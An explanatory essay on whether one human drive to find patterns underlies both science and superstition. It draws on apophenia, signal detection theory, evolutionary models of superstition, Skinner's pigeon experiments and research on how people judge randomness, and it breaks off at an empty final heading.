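# Does the human drive to find patterns underlie both science and superstition?

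## What does it mean to say that science and superstition share a source?

People learn much of what they know about causes by noticing that one thing follows another. Someone eats mussels, is violently sick that night, and concludes that the mussels caused it. An athlete wins a match in a particular pair of socks and concludes that the socks helped. Edge's *Everyday Apophenia* counts this among the errors that healthy, intelligent people make all the time. Both the diner and the athlete inferred from a single occasion that because B came after A, A caused B. The diner's belief is probably true, because mussels can carry toxins, but the athlete's is a superstition, because socks cannot bring luck.

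The diner and the athlete reason in the same way, so the difference must come partly from the facts about mussels and socks, and partly from what happens afterwards. The diner may hear that everyone else at the table fell ill. The athlete could test the socks by playing ten matches with them and ten without, but probably doesn't want to risk it.

Many writers generalise from cases like these, claiming that the human habit of looking for patterns and turning them into explanations gives us both science and superstition. In *The Golden Bough*, a study of magic and religion first published in 1890, James Frazer traced magic to the association of ideas. A magician who associates things by similarity expects to produce an effect by imitating it, and one who associates things by contact expects that whatever he does to an object will also affect the person who once touched it. Frazer thought these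 principles essential to the working of the mind. He held that they lead to science when applied legitimately and to magic, "the bastard sister of science", when they are not. According to the anthology *Defining Magic*, Edward Tylor had earlier explained magic in much the same way. Frazer's formula leaves open the hard question of what counts as a legitimate application. He also conceded that it is almost a tautology to call magic false, because any magic that worked would count as science.

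### The terms

Here, a pattern is a relation among events or features that holds beyond the cases already seen, so that knowing some of them helps predict others. A sequence can look regular without having a pattern in this sense. For the psychological experiments in *Connecting the dots*, Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017) took 100 coin tosses from a website that generates random numbers and divided them into ten strings of ten. The first string, HTHHHHHHTH, reads the same in both directions. About one in 32 strings of ten tosses does that by chance, and the symmetry doesn't help predict the eleventh toss. The experimenters call seeing a pattern in random or unrelated stimuli "illusory pattern perception".

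Pareidolia is the special case of finding a meaningful image or sound in something vague, such as a face in the moon or a voice in the noise of a fan. It happens to trained observers too. In 1877 astronomers thought they saw faint straight lines on Mars, and some took them for canals. The lines disappeared when telescopes and photographs improved.

A superstition is a belief or practice that assumes a causal link for which there is no good evidence. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* defines it more strictly, as a belief that rests on a false conception of causation. Defining it by evidence is safer, because a superstition might turn out to be true by luck. It also matters whether superstition is a belief or a behaviour. The same paper treats it as primarily a belief, which need not affect behaviour. A person can believe in fate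 or karma without acting on it. Biologists who model superstition in animals have only behaviour to work with. When the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko published such a model, the psychologist Bruce Hood told The Independent that their definition was "very narrow" and that the model left out the psychology of superstitious belief.

Noticing a pattern means noticing that things go together. An explanatory narrative also gives a reason why they do, by ordering events into a connected story of causes, motives and outcomes. In an extreme example, the philosophers Ritunnano and Bortolotti (2021), in *Do delusions have and give meaning?*, quote a psychiatric patient to whom it suddenly occurred one night that a certain Miss L. was behind all the terrible things of the past few years, partly by telepathy. The patient now had someone to blame for the same events, and felt that life made sense.

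### How a psychiatric term came to cover everybody

Apophenia means seeing meaningful connections between unrelated things. The word goes back to the German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad, who in 1958 published a study of how schizophrenia begins. Ritunnano and Bortolotti describe the first two phases. In the first, which Conrad named the trema, the patient feels an unbearable suspense, like an actor about to go on stage, and senses that something is going on without knowing what. In the second, the apophany, which Conrad named from the Greek for "away" and "to show", the patient has a revelation of a hidden meaning intended for them personally, and the dread lifts. *Understanding delusions*, a review of theories of delusion, lists three further stages, in which the psychosis intensifies, the new meanings harden into a settled view of the world, and the patient finally withdraws.

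According to Slate (2014), the Swiss psychologist Peter Brugger brought the term "apophenia" into English in 2001, in a chapter for a book about hauntings and poltergeists. Brugger used it for a general weakness of human thinking, the tendency "to see order in random configurations". Later psychologists treated this tendency as a measurable trait that varies across the whole population. *Apophenia as the disposition to false positives* (2020) tested 1,193 people on computer tasks, such as identifying digits and recognising emotions, and used their false alarm rates to measure apophenia.

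So one word now covers an overwhelming personal revelation, a common human weakness, and an error rate on a computer task. These may well be related, but a finding about error rates does not automatically apply to revelations, so it helps to check which of them an experiment measured.

### Shermer's patternicity

Shermer (2008), an American science writer and the publisher of the magazine Skeptic, gave the best-known modern statement of the thesis in *Patternicity*, a column in Scientific American. He used "patternicity" to mean the tendency to find meaningful patterns in meaningless noise, and used it to explain why people see the Virgin Mary on the side of a building or hear the dead on the radio. He described brains as "belief engines" that evolved to connect the dots. Sometimes A really is connected to B, and an animal that learns this can make predictions that help it survive. Shermer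 called this association learning and said that all animals do it, from tiny worms to humans. Sometimes A is not connected to B, and the animal learns the link anyway. Shermer argued that such mistakes usually do little harm, and cited Foster and Kokko's model in support.

He added that we did not evolve a "Baloney Detection Network" to separate true patterns from false ones, so we need science to correct our errors through replication and peer review.

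The remark about correction is too strong, because association learning already has some correction built in. A dog that has learned to expect food at the sound of a bell will stop expecting it if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. People also drop many hunches without formal scientific review. Shermer needs only the weaker claim that unaided correction is inconsistent and that science corrects errors more thoroughly.

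### Three claims in one

The column also combines three claims that need not all be true. The "engine" is a claim about capacity. Shermer's conclusion that people believe weird things because of "our evolved need to believe nonweird things" is about a drive, and his remark about replication and peer review is about a filter.

The shared-capacity claim is that the same mental processes produce both scientific hypotheses and superstitions. Hood holds a version of it, in which the ability to make sense of our surroundings is the mechanism behind superstitious belief. To support the claim, a researcher would have to identify a process that, without itself changing, yields true beliefs when the evidence is good and false ones when the evidence is a run of coincidences. The psychologist Brendan Maher argued for something similar even in the case of delusions. According to *Understanding delusions*,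 he held that the patient's perceptions are abnormal but the reasoning that explains them is "entirely normal". Personality research offers a different kind of support. *The neuromodulator of exploration*, a theory of what dopamine does in personality, links the tendency to detect covariance (that two things vary together) both to openness to experience and to apophenia. Evidence against the claim would be a process that contributes to superstition but plays no part in forming hypotheses, or the reverse.

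The claim that science and superstition share a source can be trivial, since both also depend on memory and language. It is worth testing only if the shared process is specific enough that the claim could be false. The claim also implies very little about differences between people. Everyone might use the same process, and superstitious people might differ from others in some other way.

The shared-drive claim is bolder. It holds that one motive, the wish for order and explanation, pushes people towards both science and superstition, so more of the motive should bring more of both. Testing it requires measuring both. Van Prooijen and colleagues list many studies in which people who lacked control or felt uncertain turned more readily to conspiracy theories, superstition or horoscopes. Even taken at face value, these studies supply only half of the evidence the claim requires. The same uncertain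 people should also gather more data or propose more testable hypotheses. If uncertainty makes them more likely to consult horoscopes but less likely to gather data, the shared-drive claim is wrong, even if science and superstition rely on the same capacity. The wish for explanation may also be more than one motive. Wanting some answer soon may be different from wanting the right answer eventually, and the two could push people in opposite directions.

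According to the filter claim, science and superstition get their ideas from the same source but test them differently. The claim draws on Francis Bacon, who complained in 1620 that the mind supposes more order in the world than it finds there, and Karl Popper, who thought a theory's origin irrelevant to its merit. It would gain support if scientific ideas turned out to begin as hunches no better than anyone else's, and if testing explained which of them survived. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* describes a suggestive experiment in which participants tried to work out what produced a reward in a task full of illusory links. People who scored high on magical ideation, a measure of belief in things like telepathy and omens, performed about as many irrelevant rituals as low scorers did, but they tested fewer hypotheses and believed more firmly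 in links they had never tested. This result fits the filter claim, though it places the filter in individual minds as well as in institutions like peer review.

Evidence that scientists' guesses are better than other people's even before testing would count against the filter claim. A chemist's hunch draws on years of other people's tested results, and if this makes it much more likely to be right, then where ideas come from matters. The shared-capacity claim could still be true, since the chemist may be applying an ordinary mental process to unusually good information.

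### Two kinds of error

All three claims concern mistakes as well as successes. A false positive is accepting a pattern that is not there, and a false negative is missing one that is. Grant, Balser and colleagues (2014), in *A False-Positive Detection Bias as a Function of State and Trait Schizotypy*, ran a simple test in which people could make either mistake. They showed 131 healthy people 216 strings of fifteen letters and had them report after each string whether they had seen a word. Some strings contained a word, some contained a made-up word, and some were only random letters. Reporting a word in random letters was a false positive (a "false alarm"), and overlooking a real word was a false negative (a "miss").

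Counting false alarms is not enough to show what is going on, because a person can make many of them for two different reasons. One is being bad at telling words from noise. The other is being quick to say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering in the 1950s, separates the two. It assumes that each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence, that this amount varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and that the curve for trials with a signal has the same width as the curve for noise but sits higher up the scale. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative c means a readiness to say yes. Both follow from two proportions, the hit rate (how often the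 observer says yes when there is a signal) and the false alarm rate (how often when there is none):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5, z(31%) is about −0.5 and z(84%) is about 1. Now compare two observers:

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
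| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 69% | 31% | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | −(0.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0 |
| B | 84% | 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 | −(1 + 0)/2 = −0.5 |

B is exactly as good as A at telling signal from noise, but says yes on less evidence. As a result, B catches more of the real signals but also sees a pattern in half of the trials where there is none, which looks like a bad case of apophenia.

Whether B's readiness is a fault depends partly on the base rate, which is how common signals are before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular trial. Over 1,000 trials the two observers make this many errors, counting false alarms and misses together:

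| Trials with a signal | Errors by A | Errors by B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 310 | 466 |
| 500 | 310 | 330 |
| 900 | 310 | 194 |

Where real patterns are rare, B is credulous. Once signals turn up in more than about 56% of trials, B makes fewer mistakes than A, with the same mind and the same threshold. (This treats the two errors as equally bad. Often they are not, which is where the evolutionary argument comes in.)

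The theory also makes Shermer's claim more exact. Taken literally, a brain that cannot distinguish true patterns from false ones has a d′ of zero. It accepts noise as often as signal, so it could not learn anything valuable about its environment. Shermer insists that our brains do learn such things, so he must mean that they have a d′ above zero and a low c. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* similarly suggests that superstitious people may differ from others in how much evidence they require before accepting a hypothesis.

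The 2020 results on apophenia don't fit this neatly. In *Apophenia as the disposition to false positives*, people who scored higher on openness and on psychoticism (mild psychosis-like traits in the general population) made more false alarms, but there was no association with misses. Lowering the threshold alone should raise false alarms and reduce misses. An observer with A's 69% hits and B's 50% false alarms has a d′ of 0.5 and a c of −0.25, and so is both readier to say yes and worse at telling signal from noise. The study may also have failed to detect a small drop in misses. Which explanation is right matters for the shared-capacity claim, because a low d′ rules out being excellent at detecting real patterns and a low threshold doesn't.

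## Why would natural selection favour seeing patterns that are not there?

Counting errors is a fair way to compare observers only if every error is equally harmful. In a run of 1,000 trials with 100 real signals, A misses 31 signals and makes 279 false alarms. B, who says yes on less evidence, misses only 16 but makes 450 false alarms, so B makes 156 more errors in all. If the signal is a predator, and a miss does more than about eleven times as much harm as a false alarm, B does better than A, and over many generations animals like B should replace animals like A.

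### A rule for acting on a possible link

Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko, the biologists whose definition of superstition Hood found too narrow, put this reasoning into a simple model in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (2009). An animal hears a rustle that may mean a predator. It can run for its burrow or ignore the sound. Running costs c, in energy and lost feeding time, and the animal pays this whether or not the predator is there. If the predator is there, running brings a benefit b. Call p the chance that a rustle really does go with a predator. On average an animal that runs gains p × b and pays c, while one that stays put gains nothing and pays nothing. So running is the better policy whenever

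p × b > c

which is the same as p > c/b. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, running pays as soon as the chance of a predator is above one in ten.

Foster and Kokko describe the inequality as a mixture of Hamilton's rule and Pascal's wager. Hamilton's rule, which describes when animals evolve to help their relatives, has the same form, with the degree of relatedness in place of p. Pascal argued that it is worth betting on God even at poor odds, because the prize is infinite. Similarly, if b is large enough, the inequality holds even when p is very small.

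When the probability p that a rustle comes from a predator is 0.15, the animal runs from every rustle and is wrong 85% of the time. At p = 0.95 it still runs every time but is wrong only 5% of the time. At p = 0.05 it never runs, so it raises no false alarms. False alarms are therefore most common when the link between rustles and predators is weak but still strong enough to make the animal run.

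This is not superstition in the strict sense. Rustles do go with predators 15% of the time, so the animal is acting on a well-supported link. People who take an umbrella when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain usually don't need it, but that doesn't make them superstitious. To produce a strict superstition, selection in the model would have to favour a response to something that never goes with the danger.

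In Foster and Kokko's extended model, an animal hears rustling in the grass, which is sometimes caused by a predator, and rustling in the trees, which is always caused by the wind. The two sounds are equally common, and the animal mistakes each for the other 30% of the time. As before, running is the better choice when the chance of a predator exceeds 0.1, but p is now the chance that a rustle in the grass means a predator. When the animal hears what sounds like grass, the sound comes from the grass 70% of the time, so the chance of a predator is 0.7 × p, which exceeds 0.1 once p passes about 0.14. When it hears what sounds like trees, the sound comes from the grass 30% of the time, so the chance of a predator is 0.3 × p, which exceeds 0.1 once p passes about 0.33. Above that point, the animal does best to run from both sounds, although no predator ever comes from the trees.

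The result depends on how badly the animal hears. With the same cost and benefit, the thresholds work out like this:

| How often it confuses the sounds | Run from "grass" once p passes | Run from "trees" once p passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.10 | never |
| 10% | 0.11 | never |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.17 | 0.25 |

It also depends on how common each noise is. If noises in the trees are nine times as common as noises in the grass, and the animal mistakes each for the other 30% of the time, then only one in 22 of the sounds it hears as coming from the trees really comes from the grass, and running from them is never worthwhile.

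Whether running from the trees counts as superstition depends partly on who is describing it. Someone who can see the branches moving will call it pointless. The animal can only hear the sound, and if p is 0.4, a sound of that kind comes with a predator 12% of the time, which makes running worthwhile by the original rule. Foster and Kokko conclude that animals that cannot work out a separate probability for each pair of events may do best to lump non-causal links in with causal ones. The athlete from the beginning could be doing something similar. If he slept well and wore particular socks before a win, he can't tell which of them helped, and repeating both takes almost no effort.

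Foster and Kokko conclude that superstitious behaviour is "an inevitable feature of adaptive behaviour in all organisms". Their model doesn't support so general a claim, since an animal with better hearing, or one living in a windier wood, should ignore rustling trees. The model does show that a habit of responding to meaningless events can survive natural selection, and under what conditions it will.

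### Learning the odds

In Foster and Kokko's model, p is given, but real animals have to learn which links hold from a limited number of experiences. The biologists Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt modelled this learning in 2011. They treated it as a "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two levers, one familiar and one not (Mills, 2011, *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck*). On each trial the player can exploit, by pulling the lever that looks better so far, or explore, by pulling the one it would learn more from. *Evolution of superstition* (2011), a blog post by a colleague of theirs, explains that the player counts as superstitious if it chooses the less profitable lever.

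Even a faultless learner can see a pattern that is not there. For example, a fisherman who catches something on half of all days gets a lucky charm. He knows nothing about it, so he treats every possible success rate with it as equally likely. He wears it on two days and catches fish on both. The standard formula (successes plus one, divided by trials plus two) puts his best estimate of the success rate with the charm at 3/4. The charm does nothing, and he would catch fish on both days one time in four without it. But he can't know that, and if the charm is little trouble to wear, he is right to go on wearing it. His estimate will then probably drift back towards one half, until the remaining difference is too small to justify the trouble. The less trouble the charm is, the longer this takes.

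If both days had been bad, his estimate would have been 1/4 and he would have put the charm away. That would have been a mistake if the charm worked, and he would never have discovered it, because he would have stopped collecting evidence. A learner who wants to avoid this error has to try unproven actions enough times to judge them fairly, and some useless ones will then seem to work by chance.

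Abbott and Sherratt found that superstitions are more likely when an individual sacrifices little by following them, relative to the perceived benefits, and when the individual's prior beliefs favour them. The effect of experience is less obvious. According to Mills, someone who starts out trusting a charm is more likely to abandon it the more often he carries it, whereas a doubter who will have many chances to test it may come to believe in it. The doubter's change of mind is presumably because only someone with plenty of time left has reason to experiment with a charm he doubts, and some who experiment will have a run of good luck.

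This comes close to supporting the shared-capacity claim, because the same learning rule leads one fisherman to adopt a charm that works and another to adopt one that doesn't. The model doesn't support the shared-drive claim, because its learner wants fish, not order or explanation. Mills quotes the psychologist Peter Killeen, who admired the model but thought it left something out. He suggested that knocking on wood feels good because it gives people back a "semblance of control".

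### Caution without false belief

Psychologists apply similar reasoning to human judgement in error management theory, which Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000. According to the theory, if one kind of mistake has regularly harmed survival or reproduction more than its opposite over evolutionary history, natural selection will favour minds that lean towards the less harmful mistake, even if they make more mistakes in total. Haselton and Buss used it to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them. They argued that an ancestral man lost some time and effort when an advance failed, but could lose the chance to have a child when he missed an opportunity. Other researchers have since used the theory to explain why people overestimate the danger from snakes, or expect an approaching sound to reach them sooner than it does.

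Error management might also explain superstition if minds generally favour the less harmful mistake. But the argument so far has been about which actions are beneficial, and a superstition is often a belief. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, discuss an example from the philosopher Stephen Stich. An omnivore that wrongly avoids a harmless food loses a meal, while one that wrongly eats a poisonous food may die, so Stich thought evolution might favour animals that falsely believe many foods to be poisonous. McKay and Dennett reply that the animal might avoid the food to be safe, without having any opinion about whether it is poisonous. Similarly, people look before they cross a quiet road even when they are almost certain that nothing is coming. If they had to bet their lives, they would bet that there was no car, but they also believe that there might be one, and that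 belief is true even when the road is empty.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, make the same point mathematically. They distinguish a biased pattern of behaviour, in which someone makes one kind of error more often than the other, from a biased belief, which departs systematically from what the evidence supports. Let z be the number of times by which the worse error is costlier than the milder one. Someone who wants to keep expected costs down should guard against the worse error whenever its chance is above

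1 / (1 + z)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, z is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The threshold falls to 25% at z = 3, 10% at z = 9 and 1% at z = 99. Foster and Kokko's animal has z = 9. It loses 0.9 if it fails to run from a real predator (the benefit of 1 minus the 0.1 it would have lost by running) and 0.1 if it runs for nothing, so the formula gives their threshold of 0.1. Because much of the fall happens at low values of z, a modest difference in harm between the two errors is enough to make a perfectly accurate believer look jumpy.

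An animal with accurate beliefs and a cautious rule for acting on them will do at least as well as one with false beliefs. If a sound is approaching, for example, the animal does best to estimate its arrival correctly and get ready early. Systematically estimating it too early is useful only if the brain cannot produce the correct estimate, perhaps because the necessary circuits would require too many resources. McKay and Efferson conclude that evolution favours false beliefs only under some constraint of this kind, but they leave open what it is. Foster and Kokko's confusable sounds are not such a constraint. Poor hearing limits an animal's evidence, but the animal could still assign the right probability, 12%, to a predator when it hears what sounds like trees.

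Johnson et al. (2013), in a review defending the theory, argue that humans would have needed to evolve biases in order to behave adaptively. The dispute is hard to settle by observing behaviour. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment in which Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett had people search for fruit and other resources on a computer and predict after each attempt whether the next would succeed. The participants guessed as though the fruit came in clumps, although the sequence was as random as coin tosses. The experimenters paid the same amount for every correct guess, so caution about the worse error can't explain the result. A false belief seems the natural explanation, but someone who knew the sequence was random could also have guessed this way, because every way of guessing earns the same on average in such a sequence. In a conclusive experiment, people would have to earn less by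 acting on the false belief.

There is also some doubt about what people inherit. In the original theory, they inherit fixed biases that reflect which errors were worse for their distant ancestors. Fox (2024) proposes that they inherit an ability to judge which error is worse, using their own experience and what others tell them, and to adjust how much evidence they require. If Fox is right, the direction of a bias should vary with upbringing and circumstances.

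McKay and Dennett reviewed the main candidates for false beliefs that are useful in themselves and accepted only positive illusions, such as an unrealistically favourable view of oneself. *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), their reply to other researchers' comments on the article, records that some doubted there was any convincing evidence for useful false beliefs, while others thought the evidence obvious.

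McKay and Dennett also borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's concept of "alief", an automatic, belief-like state that affects behaviour directly. It fits many superstitions better than belief does. A visitor who trembles on the glass floor of the Grand Canyon Skywalk doesn't believe that she is in danger, but part of her reacts as if she were. Many people who touch wood would probably describe themselves similarly. Error management can explain why a person touches wood while thinking it almost certainly useless, since the person loses nothing by doing it, but it is much less able to explain why someone would be sure that it works.

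### Skinner's pigeons

The best-known evidence that animals actually learn links that aren't there comes from the American psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper "'Superstition' in the pigeon". Skinner put hungry pigeons in cages where a machine gave them food for five seconds in every fifteen, whatever they did. Nearly every bird developed a habit. One turned counterclockwise about the cage, one kept tossing its head as if lifting a bar, and others swung their heads or hopped from side to side.

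Skinner's explanation was accidental reward. A bird happens to be turning when food arrives, so it turns more, which makes it likelier to be turning when the next food arrives. To support this, he stopped feeding one of the hopping birds until the hopping had almost died out. When he started the food again, the bird took up walking around the cage instead. Because the bird swapped one habit for another so easily, chance seems the likely cause.

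Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, point out that apart from a single record of one bird's steps, Skinner gave only informal descriptions of what he saw. Textbooks and popular science have nevertheless repeated his explanation ever since, often without mentioning what more careful observers found.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded second by second what six pigeons did. Some of the birds got food regardless of their behaviour, at times every 12 seconds and at other times at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. In another condition, birds had to peck a key to get food. Just after eating, the birds circled, flapped or pecked at the floor, and these activities varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval they switched to another activity that lasted until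 the food came, and for every bird that got free food at regular intervals this was eventually pecking. If accidental reward had shaped this final habit, it should have differed from bird to bird. The sequence was also much the same whether or not the bird had to peck to get its food.

Staddon and Simmelhag compared the way pigeons peck when they expect food to the way Pavlov's dogs salivated. They cited an experiment by Williams and Williams in which pigeons kept pecking a lit key even though each peck cancelled the food that was about to come. If the birds had been pecking because they had learned that it brought food, they should have stopped.

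In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas used Skinner's timing, giving four birds food for five seconds in every fifteen. Within the first two days, the birds were behaving almost identically. After eating, they circled away from the feeder, then came back and moved up and down along the wall that contained it, bobbing their heads, bumping the wall with their breasts and scratching at it with their feet. Unlike Staddon and Simmelhag's birds, they never pecked that wall. They showed pieces of nearly everything Skinner had described, but as parts of one common routine.

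Timberlake and Lucas then tried to make a trained action coincide with the arrival of food. They trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then switched them to free food. In another experiment, they withheld the food if a bird was near the feeder in the last three seconds before it was due. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that in both cases the pigeons still tended to fall into the same routine along the wall. When Timberlake and Lucas put the feeder in the middle of the floor, the birds circled it, much as pigeons do when they look for grain on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the behaviour consists of pieces of the species' normal way of finding food. In later work by Fernandez and Timberlake, doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved similarly, while chickens scratched and pecked at the floor, as wild chickens do.

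Skinner's pigeons are therefore poor evidence that animals form false causal beliefs. Staddon and Simmelhag's birds had even picked up a real pattern. When food came every twelve seconds, they started their final activity six to eight seconds after eating, but when it could come at any time, they started after about two seconds. Accidental reward seems to have little effect on people too. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study in which Koichi Ono gave 20 students three levers to pull and awarded points regardless of what they did. Only three developed consistent superstitions.

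### Can a pigeon tell what it caused?

Watching a bird turn in circles doesn't show whether it thinks the turning produced the food. In 1978 Peter Killeen found a way to test such beliefs. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe repeated his method in 2023 and describe it in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability*. A pigeon pecked at a lit key in the centre of a panel. Sometimes a peck turned the light off, and sometimes the light went off by itself. Two side keys then lit up, which in effect let the bird report whether it had turned off the light. It got food for pecking the right-hand key if it had and the left-hand key if it hadn't.

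Killeen's birds were correct in 80 to 90% of trials. They were more likely to answer "I did it" if they had pecked just before the light went off, which is a sensible but imperfect clue. They also leaned towards whichever answer earned the larger reward. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was good and their criterion moved with the payoffs, as one would expect from Foster and Kokko's rule. Killeen concluded that superstition comes from bias, not from an inability to detect causes.

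Gomes-Ng and colleagues tested six pigeons and added two other events. In some conditions the bird got three seconds of food, and in others three seconds of darkness, before it answered. The birds judged best when the light simply went off. They did worse after darkness, and after food they were close to chance, even with extra training. (Only the difference between the light and the food was statistically reliable, and there were few birds.)

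This matters for Killeen's conclusion because Skinner's birds were getting food. A pigeon that can't tell whether it caused the food, and has no preference between the answers, will report that it did about half of the times when it didn't. Low sensitivity is therefore enough to produce many false positives without any bias. It isn't clear, though, that the birds failed to notice the cause. In 1984, Killeen and J. P. Smith suggested that eating disrupts the memory of what came before it. Gomes-Ng and colleagues think it more likely that a bird remembers its answer by turning towards the correct key, and that having to turn away to eat disrupts this.

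Gomes-Ng and colleagues also looked for a general tendency to answer "I did it" and found none. All six birds preferred the key on the right. That key meant "I did it" for three of them and "I didn't do it" for the other three, so the preference probably had more to do with the position of the perch than with judgements about causes. The researchers consider this somewhat inconsistent with the idea that evolution has predisposed animals to assume that their actions have effects.

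It does count against a fixed predisposition of that kind, but it is weaker evidence against error management, because the experiment gave the birds no reason to favour either answer. The two kinds of trial were equally common, correct answers on both earned food equally often, and every wrong answer led to the same short wait in the dark. A bird following Foster and Kokko's rule would have shown no bias under those conditions. Killeen's birds, for which one answer brought a greater reward, did show a bias. Apart from Killeen's 1978 study and his study with Smith, Gomes-Ng and colleagues knew of no other published experiment in which animals reported whether they had caused something.

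## How do people mistake chance for a pattern, and coincidence for a cause?

Killeen's pigeons had to judge the cause of one event at a time, but people often have to decide whether a run of events, such as five bad hands at cards or an illness in several houses on one street, needs a cause at all. To do that they need some idea of what chance looks like, and most people's idea is wrong.

### What people expect of chance

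Twenty tosses of a fair coin contain at least four heads or four tails in a row 77% of the time, and at least five in a row 46% of the time. Most people expect fewer such streaks. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, used the alternation rate to compare several decades of experiments. This rate is the number of times a sequence switches from one symbol to the other, divided by the number of times it could have switched. HHTHT switches three times out of a possible four, so its rate is 0.75. A fair coin averages 0.5. When people make up random sequences, they switch about 60% of the time, and when they judge ready-made ones, they find those with a rate of about 0.6 the most random. In an experiment by Falk, people also thought a grid of black and white squares with the amount of clumping expected by chance was less random than a grid whose colours alternated more.

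Towards the end of the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters, especially on the poorer parts of the city (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007, *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*). R. D. Clarke of the Prudential Assurance Company later divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares, counted how many of 537 bombs had landed in each, and found that the counts were what chance would produce.

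Expecting chance to look tidy also leads to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after several reds a roulette wheel is due for a black. Falk and Konold cite interviews in which casino players instead explained such streaks by luck, which they regarded as a force separate from both chance and skill. These players added a cause rather than revising their idea of chance.

People see patterns in meaningless streaks and clusters (false positives), but they also accept sequences that alternate too often as random (false negatives). Researchers make the second mistake too. In 1962 the psychologist Alberoni showed people a supposedly random sequence with an alternation rate of 0.81, and all of them agreed that it was random. Falk and Konold suspect that he made up the sequence himself.

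The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1972 that people make this error because they expect even a short stretch of a random sequence to resemble the whole, with about equal numbers of heads and tails and no obvious order. A short sequence can only do that by alternating too much. Falk and Konold thought this described the error more than it explained it, since it doesn't predict how much extra alternation people expect. They proposed that people unconsciously look for a short description of the sequence and call it random when they fail to find one. "Ten heads" is easier to remember than XOXXXXOOOX, for example. To test the idea, they had ten people memorise sequences of 21 symbols. The sequences that took longest to memorise were largely the ones that other people had rated most random (a correlation of 0.89). A mathematical measure of the sequences' unpredictability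 matched the ratings much less well (0.54).

This shows that the two judgements go together, but not that one causes the other. Gronchi and Sloman (2021), in *Regular and random judgements are not two sides of the same coin*, used reaction times to compare the two explanations and concluded that each is partly right.

### Chance or something else?

Someone stops at a traffic light behind eight cars, all of them black, and wonders whether a foreign dignitary is in town. Eight cars of assorted colours wouldn't raise the question. Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, use this example to argue that people who seem bad at judging probability are often answering a different question. They are not working out how probable the cars are. They are working out whether chance or some regular process is more likely to have produced them. On this account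 a sequence x seems random to the degree that this quantity is high:

randomness(x) = log [P(x | random) / P(x | regular)]

P(x | random) is the probability of getting exactly that sequence by chance, and P(x | regular) is the probability of getting it from a regular process. The logarithm of the ratio is positive when the sequence is more probable under chance and negative when it is more probable under a regular process.

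Take eight tosses of a coin. Any particular sequence has a probability of 1/256 if the coin is fair. Suppose that the only regular process anyone has in mind is a weighted coin, and that every degree of weighting is equally likely. The probability of eight heads is then 1/9. The other scores, with logarithms to base 2, work out like this:

| Sequence | P(x \| random) | P(x \| regular) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
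| HHHHHHHH | 1/256 | 1/9 | −4.8 |
| HTHTTHTT | 1/256 | 1/504 | +1.0 |
| HTHTHTHT | 1/256 | 1/630 | +1.3 |

A fair coin is as likely to produce HHHHHHHH as HTHTTHTT in eight flips, but most people say that HTHTTHTT is more likely. HTHTTHTT is, however, better evidence that the coin is fair.

A short sequence of coin flips can give strong evidence against chance but only weak evidence for it. Eight heads in eight flips favour a weighted coin by 28 to 1, while four heads and four tails, the most balanced result possible, favour a fair one by only about 2.5 to 1, because a slightly weighted coin can easily produce balanced results too. Williams and Griffiths (2013), in *Why Are People Bad At Randomness*, also point out that small random samples often contain some structure by accident. It is therefore hard to tell chance from regularity from only a few cases.

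The third row shows a flaw in the example. A weighted coin can't account for strict alternation, so HTHTHTHT is rated the most random of the three, though nobody would judge it that way. Griffiths and colleagues therefore add regular processes that repeat one symbol or alternate between two, and treat repetition as simpler and more likely. This makes a run of one symbol a stronger sign of regularity than an alternating stretch of the same length, so the sequences that look most random have slightly fewer repeats than chance would produce. The model reproduces Falk and Konold's peak at an alternation rate above 0.5. Its correlation with their ratings is nearly perfect (0.99), but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers adjusted two numbers to fit the averages for ten sequences.

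If the model is right, the bias comes from assuming that repetition is common in regular processes, which may well be true. Wilke and Barrett's participants made the same assumption when they guessed as if fruit came in clumps.

Griffiths and colleagues also analysed a 1987 experiment by Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden in which people sorted short sequences into random and non-random ones. Half of the sequences came from a fair coin. If people weigh the evidence correctly, as one version of the model assumes, the model fits their answers only if they began by thinking a regular source was about five times as likely as a random one. In signal detection terms, such a starting belief is a bias toward reporting a pattern.

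### When is a coincidence evidence?

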